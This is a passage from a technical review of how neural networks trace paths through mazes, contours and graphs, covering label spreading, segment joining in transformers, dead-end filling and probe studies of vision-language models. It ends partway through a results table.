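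The multiscale network also keeps the label from fading. Each recurrent unit is under constant inhibition, which an active neighbour lifts. The unit's activity can then rise only as far as its feedforward input allows, so the label neither grows without limit nor fades. In the 2024 network, by contrast, the enhancement weakened along longer curves. After training on curves of at most seven pixels, all five multiscale networks correctly traced 15 test curves of 30 pixels.

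The networks did not learn to choose a scale from reward, however. Mollard and colleagues first trained the feedforward units directly to recognize which receptive fields were safe, then trained the recurrent units by reward. When they trained both together, the networks did not consistently use all four scales. The experiment shows that a front with variable speed can work and matches the recordings, but not that training on answers alone would produce one.

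### Pathfinder and a stricter test of connection

In *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models* (2020), Linsley, Ashok and colleagues made a spreading label visible on Pathfinder. They used the version with 14-dash contours and had the network mark every pixel of the target contour instead of answering yes or no. Their main network, the hGRU, is a convolutional network that updates one recurrent layer repeatedly, here for six steps. After each step, they applied the network's final readout to its current state to get a heat map of the pixels it would mark if it stopped there. The maps show the network tracing the target contour over the six steps.

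By the end, the marked area matched the true contour with a score of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect overlap. A feedforward control with the same six steps but separate parameters for each, about three times as many in total, scored 0.78. The control could have used the same parameters at every step, so its lower score must be due to the parameters it learned in training.

Linsley and colleagues then ran the hGRU for 40 steps instead of six, and its segmentation deteriorated. The bare spreading rule would keep its segmentation, because nothing changes once the label covers the contour. The hGRU had learned dynamics that passed through the right answer at step six without settling there. They fixed this with a training penalty that encourages the state to settle. The network still scored 0.98, kept its segmentation to step 40, and did better on contours of 20 and 25 dashes, which it had not seen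 in training.

Even a network that clearly traces is therefore not guaranteed to keep its label. In a feedforward network, the label has to last only until the output, since no layers follow in which it could break down. The heat maps are also limited evidence for persistence, because the training target was the whole contour and the network had to have every part of it marked at step six. The target did not require the network to mark the contour gradually.

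It is also unclear whether Pathfinder requires tracing. Mollard and colleagues, citing work by Houtkamp and Roelfsema, argue that a network can solve it in parallel because the dashes in a contour are aligned and the other elements are not. That argument is weaker for the version with two long contours, where the dashes in both are aligned and the network has to tell which contour each mark is on.

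In *Towards a more general understanding of the algorithmic utility of recurrent connections*, Larsen and Druckmann removed this ambiguity by defining connection exactly. Their task uses images whose pixels are either on or off. The network must label every "on" pixel that has a path of "on" pixels, without diagonal moves, to the edge of the image. Tag propagation solves this by applying the spreading rule from all the "on" edge pixels at once.

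The extra starting points can greatly reduce the number of steps. If the 7 by 7 serpentine filled the whole image, every cell of its corridor would be within three steps of the edge, so tag propagation would finish in three steps, compared with 30 from the top left corner alone. Path distance must therefore be measured from the nearest starting point.

### Plan-extension kernels in a Sokoban network

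*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the connections that carry a spreading label. It studies a recurrent convolutional network that had learned the game Sokoban from rewards alone. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares and can't pull them back. The network runs three layers three times before each move, for an effective depth of nine layers.

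The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one value per square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel and interpreted all but 21. In 59 channels, which they call path channels, activity marks the future route of a box, the player or both. For example, high activity at a square in a "box right" channel means the player will push a box to the right from that square. The label therefore encodes direction as well as position.

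They then examined the kernels (the small grids of weights in a convolution) that connect these channels from one repetition to the next, and averaged those that link channels for the same direction. One part of the averaged kernel for "box right" copies activity one square to the right, which extends a route forward from a box. Another part copies it one square to the left, which extends a route backward from a target. The plan therefore grows from both ends, as in the hand-written network of Earle and colleagues. Kernels between channels for different directions allow turns, but their weights are smaller, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

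Several experiments tested this account:

- Erasing the stored values of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels.
- Changing the activity of the box channels made the player take a different, chosen move in 86.3% of attempts. The figure was only 53.2% for the channels that track the player, which matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.
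- On zig-zag levels, which resemble the serpentine, the network failed on grids larger than 15 by 15 because activity faded along the route. Multiplying the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve zig-zags up to 25 by 25. On a different level, a factor of 1.4 made the activity chaotic.

Taufeeque and colleagues also manipulated the fronts directly by loading two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7. When both routes were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one, whose activity was stronger on arrival. When they left the longer route three squares short, the network chose the shorter one. The network therefore seems to usually prefer short routes because their fronts connect first, not because it counts the squares.

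The Sokoban network can also remove a label. Walls produce negative activity, which the same kernels carry back along a failed route, erasing it so that another can form. In 512 levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found squares whose activity collapsed next to a negative value, then made that value positive. This prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 48.9% in those for imminent moves. Some recurrent maze solvers use only removal, filling dead ends until just the route is left.

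Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar extension kernels. The account is incomplete and does not explain how the network switches between boxes. But the kernel experiments show which connections move the front, which a heat map cannot do.

### What to look for in a stack of layers

Most of these cases share four features that an experimenter could measure in a feedforward network, with layers in place of time steps.

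Early layers should respond equally to the target and the distractor. Equal responses are informative only in layers whose receptive fields include the starting mark, because responses in earlier layers cannot differ.

The difference between the two should then appear at points in order of their distance along the path. The comparison has to be between points on the same curve, and it should allow for ties and for slow stretches that delay every point beyond them.

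The distractor should gain little activity, which the modulation index can measure. The most useful distractor points to check are those closest to the start in straight-line distance, since influence that simply grew outward would reach them early.

Finally, points behind the front should keep the label while the front moves on. Curves without branches are the best images for this test, because erasing some of the labels may help a network solve a maze.

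## One step per layer or joined segments: transformers on trees and graphs

A network that spreads a label along a path from one marked point needs a layer for every step. Segment joining needs far fewer layers. Every point on the path builds its own segment at the same time, and the segments then join, so the length of path each one covers multiplies from layer to layer. The clearest evidence about which method deep networks learn comes from transformers trained on small trees and graphs, because researchers have traced the computation inside several of them.

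### How joining multiplies the reach

Suppose every node in a graph has a list of nodes that it can reach. At layer 0, the list contains only the node itself and its direct neighbours. Each later layer extends a node's list by adding the list of every node already on it. With *S*ₗ(*i*) for the list of node *i* at layer *l*, the rule is

*S*ₗ(*i*) = the union of *S*ₗ₋₁(*k*) over all *k* in *S*ₗ₋₁(*i*).

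If the lists at one layer cover a path distance of *r*, the lists at the next layer cover 2*r*. For any node 2*r* steps from *i*, the node halfway along the path is on the list of *i*, and the far node is on the halfway node's list.

Suppose the cells in the serpentine maze are numbered from 0 at the start to 30 at the far end. The list of cell 0 reaches cell 1 at layer 0, then cells 2, 4, 8 and 16 over the next four layers. At layer 5 it adds the list of cell 16, which already reaches the end of the corridor. Cells in the middle of the corridor build up their lists from the first layer onward, whereas with spreading they would stay unchanged until the front reached them.

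The same calculation can be written with matrices. Let *A* be the adjacency matrix, which has a row and a column for each node, a 1 wherever two nodes are neighbours, and 1s on the diagonal. The entry of *A*ᵏ in row *i* and column *j* counts the ways to get from *i* to *j* in *k* moves, where staying put counts as a move. It is above zero exactly when the path distance between *i* and *j* is at most *k*. Spreading starts with a column marking the start node and multiplies it by *A* at every layer. Joining uses repeated squaring, which multiplies the whole matrix by itself to give *A*², then *A*⁴, *A*⁸ and so on.

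Joining segments by squaring uses fewer layers than spreading but needs more storage. For the serpentine's 31-cell corridor, spreading stores 31 numbers, one per cell, while joining stores 961, one for every pair of cells.

Some attention layers can multiply three copies of the matrix instead of two, which triples the reach. The greatest path distance covered after each layer is then:

| Layers | Spreading | Doubling | Tripling |
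|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 27 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 81 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 243 |

A path distance of 30 takes 30 layers of spreading, 5 of doubling or 4 of tripling.

Joining segments can still be an unrolled recurrence, because every squaring is the same operation. Finding that reach doubles at each layer of a trained network would therefore rule out one step per layer, but it would not show that successive layers do different things.

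### Climbing a tree one level per layer

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, such as the names of nodes. Each token's position has its own vector of activations, and every layer adds a correction to it, as in a ResNet. Unlike a ResNet, a transformer has attention heads. A head compares a query from one position with keys from the others and copies information from the positions that match best. These positions can be anywhere in the sequence, so one layer can connect two distant tokens.

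Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's edges as pairs of tokens (parent, then child), followed by a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf (a node without children). The network must output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

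The tree makes one direction of search much easier than the other. Going down from the root, the network would have to choose between branches, but every node has only one parent, so there is only one way up from the goal. The network works upward:

1. The first layer copies each edge's parent onto the position of its child, so that the child's position holds the complete edge. It also copies the goal to the last position in the sequence.
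2. In each later layer, the head finds the edge whose child is the node most recently reached, and copies the parent to the last position. Brinkmann and colleagues call this a deduction head.

Five layers of deduction heads can climb five edges. If the root is only four edges above the goal, the head in the sixth layer does not climb further.

Probes support the first step. Brinkmann and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines misses and false identifications into a number from 0 to 1. From the child's position, a probe identified the edge with an F1 of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. The F1 for identifying the goal from the last position rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

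Brinkmann and colleagues' evidence for the climb comes from an intervention called causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 4 only delivers the node three edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position. They swapped each head's output between trees matched in this way, and the network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. Each head's contribution to the answer therefore depends almost entirely on the node it is thought to deliver.

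This transformer is a trained feedforward network with separate parameters in every layer, and it advances one step per layer by repeating nearly the same operation. The spreading rule gives each cell along a maze route its own label, but the transformer accumulates the climbed route at the last position. A probe applied to the position of each node on the route could therefore miss it entirely.

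### Several climbs at once

A 16-node tree can contain paths longer than five edges. For these, the network starts additional climbs from other nodes in the tree. It runs them at positions that hold commas or whose information the first layer has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call the tokens at these positions register tokens.

A register token's starting node cannot depend on the goal, because the goal comes later in the sequence and a causal mask blocks information from later positions. The starting node is mostly fixed for each register position. The register at position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, but it starts from another node if node 6 is a leaf or hasn't appeared yet.

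The last two layers then join the pieces. Suppose the last position holds the stretch from B through C to the goal, and a register holds the stretch from A through E to B. Because both stretches include B, the network can copy the register's stretch to the last position and move up several levels at once.

Two experiments test this account. After layer 4, a probe could read the expected stretch from the register positions with an F1 of 0.93. Brinkmann and colleagues then replaced the registers' activations after layer 4 with those from another tree. The swap had no effect on paths of up to four edges and almost none at five, but a clear effect on longer ones. This is what we would expect if the registers matter only when a single climb is too short to cover the path.

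The network also relies on a heuristic when paths are long. Its last two layers raise the score of any child of the current node that has children of its own. A probe for the current node's children had an F1 of 0.00 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. The heuristic works well in this dataset because a 16-node tree with a long path has few other branches. The network's accuracy on long paths therefore overstates how long a path it can trace by joining segments.

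Brinkmann and colleagues limited their analysis to inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the model was trained on edges in random order. Preliminary observations suggested that the model handles other orders with similar mechanisms but different registers.

### Joined segments in general graphs

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) studies directed graphs without cycles, in which a node can have several parents. The network receives the edges, a start and a goal, and has to name the next node on a route from start to goal. The difficulty depends on the look-ahead, roughly the number of steps the network must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

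In ordinary random graphs, the look-ahead is nearly always one or two. A six-layer transformer trained on them had low accuracy at a look-ahead of five, even though the training data contained some examples with that look-ahead. Saparov and colleagues therefore designed a balanced dataset in which all look-aheads were equally common. They also added edges to prevent the model from relying on simple tricks, such as recognizing the start as the only node without a parent. The graphs had up to 41 nodes, which allowed look-aheads of up to 20. A network trained on this dataset had nearly perfect accuracy at every look-ahead.

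That result rules out a search that moves one step per layer, because six layers could cover at most six steps from one end, or 12 from both ends at once. A network that chooses correctly at a look-ahead of 20, without a shortcut, has to combine longer pieces of the path.

To find out how, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the network's computation separately for each input:

1. They ran the network and recorded all its activations and attention weights.
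2. In the last layer, they changed each attention weight that feeds the answer, first to zero and then to a large value. If the score of the chosen answer dropped enough, they marked that link as important.
3. They did the same in earlier layers, and also marked links that altered the important ones in the last layer.
4. For each important link, they replaced a node's name in the input, or erased the information about a token's position, to find out which parts of the input had caused the link.
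5. Working up from the first layer, they kept a link only if earlier links could have supplied the information it depended on. They then removed links that did not lead to the output.

This leaves a diagram of which positions passed information to which, and why. Saparov and colleagues searched it for path merging, their name for segment joining, in which one node's position takes in the set of reachable nodes held at another node's position. They counted an input as explained if every node on the route from start to goal had an unbroken series of merges leading to the final answer.

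Saparov and colleagues analysed 2,000 inputs, 100 for each look-ahead. Path merging explained almost all of them in the trained networks, and they did not find it when they applied their method to an untrained network with random weights. This is a fairly easy test, since a method could pass it and still fail to tell two learned algorithms apart. When sorting the links in the finished diagrams, they discarded any that were neither merges nor copies from nodes reachable from the start or the goal. They acknowledge that the network may use other methods alongside merging on some inputs.

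Extending a long stretch by a single edge also counts as a merge, so finding merges does not by itself show that reach doubles. Saparov and colleagues checked what share of merges combined the largest sets available at that layer, and it was well below 100%. Their explanation is that the network did not need to be efficient. If every layer doubled the reach, five layers would cover 32 steps, and the longest search was 20 steps.

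Inefficient merging also explains why one network trained on look-aheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer. If the network had always doubled its reach, it would have been able to cover 16 steps once it could cover 12.

The two transformers therefore lie between the two idealized methods. Brinkmann and colleagues' network climbs one step at a time and joins segments only near the end. Saparov and colleagues' network trained on the balanced dataset joins segments throughout, but often fewer than it could. The causal mask is one plausible reason for the difference, because it limits which positions in the first network can collect useful segments, and the second network had no mask. The tasks also differ, and no experiment has separated these causes.

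Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size, with 236 million examples per run. The share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the maximum size increased. Larger networks did not consistently help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, network size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to solve the task. Letting the network write out its search in steps made the task easier, but performance still declined on larger graphs.

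### How training data select the algorithm

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, explain one way training can go wrong. They study a "disentangled" transformer, in which each layer appends its output to the representation instead of adding it. The model receives a graph's adjacency matrix and must determine which pairs of nodes are connected by a path.

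They prove that, with suitable weights, such a network with *L* layers can handle every graph whose connected nodes are at most 3ᴸ steps apart. The factor of three comes from two operations in each attention layer. Suppose each node's list contains the nodes within *m* steps of it. The attention score between two nodes is positive if their lists share an entry, which happens when the nodes are within 2*m* steps of each other. The layer then copies the other node's list, which extends *m* steps further, for a total of 3*m*.

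In the serpentine, with a reach of 9, cell 0's list runs from 0 to 9 and cell 18's list runs from 9 to 27. Both lists include cell 9, so cell 0 receives everything up to cell 27 in one layer. Reaching the far end, at cell 30, takes one more layer.

Ye and colleagues also prove an upper limit on distance. If none of the weights is negative, every network of this kind with *L* layers makes a mistake on some graph with a path distance of 3ᴸ + 1. Their trained networks stayed within this limit even when the weights could be negative. A two-layer network was at least 99% accurate only for pairs up to 9 steps apart, and a three-layer network only for pairs up to 27 steps apart. A standard two-layer transformer had the same 9-step cut-off.

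Trained transformers do not always learn this algorithm. Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but almost always failed on a graph made of two separate chains of ten nodes. The ends of each chain are nine steps apart, a distance two layers can handle.

The networks had learned to rely on how many neighbours each node has. In a random graph, two nodes with many neighbours are probably connected. The networks also failed on graphs made of two separate, densely linked clusters, where every node has many neighbours but no path runs between the clusters.

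The analysis splits the disentangled network's weights into two parts. One part combines information only between nodes that share entries in their lists, and it computes the powers of *A*. The other part adds up information over the whole graph and sends the total to every node, which produces the neighbour-counting rule. Training data pull the two parts in different directions:

- A connected pair within 3ᴸ steps rewards the first part.
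- A connected pair farther apart rewards only the second part, because the first cannot reach that far.
- A graph with separate pieces penalizes the second part, which predicts connections that do not exist.

The network keeps the neighbour-counting rule when too many training graphs contain connected pairs beyond its reach. The proof assumes non-negative weights, symmetrical treatment of all nodes and a modified training loss. Ye and colleagues then tested the prediction on standard transformers without those assumptions. After they removed every training graph with a path distance above nine, the two-layer transformer now solved the two chains.

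The best training set still included the longest paths that the network could handle. A one-layer disentangled network, which has a limit of three steps, generalized best when the data included distances of exactly three. It still generalized well when a small share of the training graphs exceeded that limit.

A related experiment shows that a network may not need to trace a path to tell whether two nodes are connected. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained transformers to classify pairs of nodes from one fixed graph as connected or not, without giving the transformers the list of edges. The networks did well on grids in which all edges point the same way along each dimension. There, one node can reach another exactly when each of the second node's coordinates is at least as large as the first's. A network that learns the coordinates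 can answer immediately by comparing them, however long the path is. The networks did poorly on graphs made of many separate chains, which have no such simple coordinates.

### What added depth makes possible

Other results concern what some set of weights could compute, whether or not training would find it. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025), the central theorem on graphs describes a transformer that decides connectivity with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. It repeats a block of two layers, and each repetition doubles the reach:

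*B*ₗ₊₁(*i*, *j*) is true if, for some node *k*, both *B*ₗ(*i*, *k*) and *B*ₗ(*k*, *j*) are true.

Here *B*ₗ(*i*, *j*) means that a path of at most 2ˡ steps leads from *i* to *j*. The first layer of the block checks every midpoint *k* for every pair, and the second checks whether any midpoint passed. This network joins segments, and it is also an unrolled recurrence because the two layers have the same weights at every repetition.

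The construction needs 17 layers to prepare the input and one to read out the answer, regardless of the graph's size. For the 31 open cells of the serpentine, five repetitions bring the total to 28 layers, only slightly fewer than the 30 needed for spreading. For a corridor of 1,000 cells, the total is 38 layers compared with 999. The input also needs an extra blank position for every combination of three nodes, which means 29,791 for the serpentine and a billion for the longer corridor.

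By the same formula, a transformer with 32 layers could decide connectivity in graphs of up to 128 nodes. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do so for graphs of every size if some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are true. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that this limit holds even if the network's width grows polynomially with the input length.

The training experiments use a different problem, in which the network must track five objects through a long series of shuffles. The length of series that a trained network could handle grew exponentially with depth, doubling with about every 4.8 extra layers. Training can therefore find solutions of logarithmic depth for at least one task that seems to require step-by-step work. The experiments don't show whether it would find the construction for connectivity.

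Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove results of both kinds for depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then backs up to try another. Their transformer writes out the search one node at a time, which means that much of the computation happens across the written steps rather than across the layers. Two layers are enough. The first prepares information that attention in the second uses to find the current node's unvisited neighbours, or to back up if there are none.

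Extra layers allow the network to look ahead before each move. For any *k* of at least three, they construct a *k*-layer transformer that recognizes which neighbouring branches lead to the goal within

1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

steps of the current node. Each added layer doubles the radius of the search, as in segment joining. With seven layers the look-ahead is 17 steps, and with eight it is 33, enough to cover the serpentine from end to end.

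The learning result covers only the two-layer version, which lacks this long look-ahead. Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer and part of the second by hand, chose the starting values, and trained the rest on examples from a single graph shape with the nodes relabelled in every possible way. They prove that gradient descent, in an idealized continuous form, then learns a search that works on every graph of the same size. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the search eventually made valid moves in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs. The doubling is therefore built by hand here, and the trained search moves one node per written step.

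### From graphs to images

Attention makes joining fast in these networks. In the fifth round of doubling on the serpentine, cell 0 needs the list of a distant cell, and an attention head can fetch it in one layer. A network of 3 by 3 convolutions can move the list only one cell per layer across the grid because of the receptive-field limit.

The remaining benefit depends on the shape of the path. In a straight corridor of 31 cells, one layer records each cell's neighbours, and the five rounds of joining then fetch lists from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 14 cells away, for a total of 30 layers. Spreading takes the same number. In the serpentine, cells far apart along the corridor are often close together on the grid, so the same five rounds fetch lists from at most 1, 2, 4, 6 and 2 cells away, for a total of 16 layers. Joining could therefore help a convolutional network on paths that double back, but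 not on straight ones.

Storage is a more serious obstacle. A Pathfinder image has 22,500 pixels, which form about 500 million pairs, far more than a ResNet's layers can store. The network would have to work with larger units, such as whole dashes. The two ends of a 14-dash contour are 13 dash-to-dash steps apart, which takes four layers of doubling or three of tripling. But Pathfinder doesn't supply a list of edges, so some layers would first have to detect the dashes and determine which ones continue each other.

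A network could also trace paths by downsampling. Each coarse cell could record which openings on its border connect to each other inside it, and later layers could merge these records into records for larger blocks. But merging two blocks can take more than one step. The serpentine's corridor crosses between the two halves of the grid in rows 1, 3, 5 and 7, so the network would have to follow it back and forth across the boundary. This is another path-tracing problem, with four crossings instead of 30 steps. The U-Net has the downsampling and upsampling stages that this method needs, but its success on Pathfinder doesn't show that it uses them this way.

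Vision transformers are more similar to the networks in these studies because they also use attention. *I Walk the Line* describes heads that follow a line across the boundary between patches. These heads could provide the initial links between neighbours that joining requires. Showing that later layers combine those links into longer segments would require experiments like Brinkmann and colleagues' head swaps.

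The effect of training data probably carries over to convolutional networks more directly than the exact limits on reach. A convolutional network that spreads a label one cell per layer also has limited reach, and training it on examples beyond that limit can favor a shortcut in the same way. This may explain why most of Ringel and de Bem's 16-layer networks learned a shortcut, since spreading a label could not have solved any maze whose route was longer than 16 steps. Retraining them only on unsolvable mazes and mazes with solutions of at most 16 steps would test that explanation.

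## Removing dead ends and revealing the whole path at once

Spreading and segment joining build up information about the route, while dead-end filling removes everything that isn't the route. In each round, it deletes open cells with fewer than two open neighbours, until no such cells remain.

Let *y*ₙ(*i*) be 1 if cell *i* is still open after round *n* and 0 otherwise, with *y*₀ equal to the original map. For every cell except the start and the goal,

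*y*ₙ(*i*) = *y*ₙ₋₁(*i*) · [at least two of the four neighbours *j* have *y*ₙ₋₁(*j*) = 1],

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. One convolution and a threshold can carry out a round, just as they can carry out a step of spreading.

### A small branching maze

In the maze below, S is the start, G is the goal, ■ is a wall and • is a cell on the route. Every other cell is numbered with the round in which the rule deletes it.

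| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 | Col. 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | S | • | • | • | • | • | • |
| Row 2 | ■ | ■ | 6 | ■ | 4 | ■ | • |
| Row 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | ■ | 3 | ■ | • |
| Row 4 | 2 | ■ | 2 | ■ | 2 | ■ | • |
| Row 5 | 1 | ■ | 1 | ■ | 1 | ■ | G |

Round 1 deletes the three tips in row 5. The cells above them now have only one open neighbour each, so round 2 deletes those cells. The fork in row 3, column 3, has lost its lower arm by then, but it still has open neighbours above and to the left. It stays until round 5, when its longer arm is gone too. After round 6, only the route is left.

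The number of rounds equals the length of the longest dead-end branch, measured from its farthest tip to the cell next to the route. Here it is six. The route has ten steps, but its length doesn't affect the number of rounds.

Filling dead ends and spreading a label take very different numbers of steps in the serpentine maze. When the marks are at its two ends, the maze has no dead ends, so filling takes no rounds, while spreading takes 30 layers. When the marks are on its first two cells, spreading takes one layer, but filling takes 29 rounds to delete the other cells from the far end.

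Dead-end filling deletes cells from the tips inward and never removes the route, but an intervention could still make it look as if a label were spreading from the start. If an experimenter erased the start mark in the small maze, the start would become a dead end. Filling would delete it in round 1, the next cell in round 2, the first junction in round 7, and then one route cell per round until only the goal was left. Differences from the normal run would therefore appear in order of path distance from the start.

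Filling can also show whether a route exists. In a maze without loops, if a wall cuts the route, filling removes every open cell except the two marks. The start therefore keeps an open neighbour only if a route exists, and that neighbour is the correct first move.

The method fails on mazes with loops, because every cell on a loop has at least two open neighbours. Opening the wall in row 5, column 4, would join two of the dead ends into a detour. Filling would then delete four cells and stop, leaving both the direct route and the detour.

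### A recurrent solver that seems to work inward

*NeuralSolver* (Esteves, Vasco and Melo, 2024) describes a recurrent network that may have learned something similar. The network repeatedly applies one 3 by 3 convolutional layer with a memory, receiving the maze each time, so information moves one pixel per iteration. One of its tasks is to choose the next move from a player's position towards a goal. After training on mazes at most 15 pixels wide, it chose correctly in every 129-pixel-wide test maze in each of ten training runs.

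Esteves and colleagues compared the network's internal state at every iteration with its state at the final iteration, and treated a position as settled once the difference disappeared. In their example mazes, the dead ends settled first and the settled area grew inward. At iteration 90 in a 35-pixel maze, the visible unsettled positions formed the route between the player and the goal. The predicted move became correct only after the state near the player had settled.

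A label spreading from the player or the goal would produce a very different order, with nearby positions settling early and remote dead ends settling late. A recurrent solver therefore does not have to spread a label along the path, even though its architecture suits that method well.

The evidence for dead-end filling is weaker. Esteves and colleagues say only that the model "appears" to start with the dead ends, and they did not alter its states to test this. Filling alone also doesn't explain why the route settled last in their maps. It never changes a route cell, so the route should look settled from the start. The network may first rule out the dead ends and then carry information about the goal along the remaining path.

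A feedforward ResNet in the same study also had perfect accuracy on new mazes of the training sizes. The maps cover only the recurrent network, so they don't show whether the ResNet also worked inward.

### An energy model that fills dead ends

The clearest learned example is CRAM, the model in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000 × Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026). CRAM assigns a number called the energy to every pattern of "on" and "off" cells. To solve a maze, it starts with every open cell on. It then repeatedly switches a random cell, chosen from those whose switch would lower the energy, until no such cell is left.

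CRAM has only 18 learned parameters for mazes. They set the costs for a cell and its neighbours in a 3 by 3 window, and the same parameters apply at every position. After training on 1,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, each with a single route, CRAM solved all 1,000 test mazes, turning off one dead-end cell with every move.

A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose each cell that is on adds 3 to the energy, and each pair of adjacent cells that are both on subtracts 2. The start and goal are always on and add nothing themselves. A dead-end cell has one neighbor that is on, so turning it off removes 3 and adds back 2, which lowers the energy by 1. A corridor cell has two such neighbors, so turning it off removes 3 but adds back 4. This would raise the energy by 1, so the cell stays on.

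In the small maze, the all-open board has an energy of 19. CRAM deletes the twelve dead-end cells, which lowers the energy to 7, where the search stops. This takes twelve moves rather than six rounds because CRAM changes one cell at a time.

The empty board, with only the start and goal on, has an energy of 0, which is lower than the correct route's. Hoover and colleagues found that the empty board also had lower energy than the solution in their trained model, in every maze they used for development. The search finds the route because it begins with the full board, where the simplified version can shorten dead ends. From the empty board, the simplified version would never move, because turning on a cell beside the start adds 3 to the energy and subtracts only 2, so it cannot extend a label.

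This is stronger evidence than the NeuralSolver maps, because the model is small enough that we can read the rule from its weights. But Hoover and colleagues chose the local window and the all-open starting board, and those choices left few other rules for the model to learn. A deep network with fewer constraints might solve the same mazes differently.

The model failed on mazes with loops. It solved none of the test mazes in the Maze-Hard benchmark until Hoover and colleagues gave each cell an additional hidden value. At every update, a cell adds up its neighbours' hidden values and divides the total by a learned constant greater than 4. The goal cell also receives a constant input.

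All the hidden values start at zero, and nonzero values spread outward from the goal, first reaching a cell *d* steps away after *d* + 1 updates. The settled values shrink with distance, so they can be used to identify which neighbour of each cell leads towards the goal. These directions link the cells into a tree without loops, and the original energy, adjusted to follow them, prunes the tree down to the route. The extended model has 29 parameters in total and solved 999 of 1,000 test mazes.

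High accuracy on mazes without loops, such as those of Schwarzschild and colleagues, is therefore poor evidence of spreading.

### A route that appears all at once

Medeiros (2026), in *TACIT*, argues that a transformer can find a maze route without any sequential search. The model turns a picture of an unsolved maze into a picture with the route in red, gradually, over a time *t* that runs from 0 to 1. The training images are blends of the unsolved maze *x*₀ and the solved one *x*₁:

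*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t* *x*₁.

From each blend, the model learns to predict the complete change, *x*₁ − *x*₀. To solve a new maze, it starts with the unsolved picture, predicts the change, adds a small fraction of it to the picture, and repeats. Each repetition is a full pass through eight transformer blocks.

Medeiros ran 20 mazes with 50 steps each and measured what share of the route's pixels had appeared. None had appeared by *t* = 0.68, but 24.8% had at *t* = 0.70 and 99.6% at *t* = 0.72. He also divided each route into a start, a middle and an end, and in all 20 mazes the three parts first appeared at the same step. He takes this as decisive evidence against the idea that the route is built sequentially, and compares it to a sudden human insight.

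The main problem is that *t* measures progress in drawing the picture, not depth in the network. With 50 steps, the model has made 35 passes, or 280 blocks of computation, by *t* = 0.70. If a label spread along the route block by block within one pass, the picture would show only the result, which could be a little red added to the whole route at once.

Training pushes the model to find the route in the first pass, because at *t* = 0 its input is the unsolved maze alone and the target is already the full difference between the two pictures. The results fit this, since five steps scored 0.969 for overlap with the correct route and 50 steps scored 0.971. Medeiros didn't test fewer than five steps, so the results don't show directly whether a single pass is enough.

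The sudden appearance probably comes from the way he counted pixels. A route pixel starts white, with red, green and blue all at 1, and ends red, with green and blue at 0. If the model predicts the change correctly, green and blue fall steadily as 1 − *t*, reaching 0.30 at *t* = 0.70 and 0.28 at *t* = 0.72. If a pixel counted as red only when both were below 0.30, nearly every route pixel in every maze would pass at about the same moment.

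The paper does not state its threshold, but one near 0.30 would explain both the sharp jump and the identical timing across mazes. A threshold of 0.50 would move the apparent insight to *t* = 0.50. Medeiros also describes a faint pink tint along the route before *t* = 0.3, so the pictures contained information about the route long before his measure detected any.

None of this shows that the transformer searches sequentially. Attention connects all 64 patches of the picture in every block, so the model could, for example, join segments instead of following the route from one end. Telling these methods apart requires examining the eight blocks within a single pass, which Medeiros leaves for future work.

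### What a dot's position reveals about the next dot

*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the layers of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In these models, a vision encoder turns image patches into vectors, and a language model uses the vectors to generate an answer. The task was to follow a line from a given starting point and name the coloured dots along it in order.

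Nearby lines made tracing much harder, even when no lines crossed. In one test, Hong and colleagues used a single spiral line of fixed length with eight dots and varied the space between its turns. GPT-5.4 named all eight dots correctly in 94.7% of the loosest spirals and 20.3% of the tightest. Human accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.6%. The model often jumped from the correct dot to one beside it on an adjacent turn.

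For the internal analysis, they used Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model with accessible activations. They kept the target line the same and added either one or two other lines near it. At the blocks of the vision encoder and the layers of the language model that they examined, they trained two linear probes on the patch containing the current dot. Probe A had to identify that dot's own colour, and probe B the colour of the next dot along the line. The results for probe B come from the encoder block where it did best:

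| Nearby lines | Whole line traced correctly | Probe A: own colour | Probe B: next dot's colour |
|---|---|---|---|
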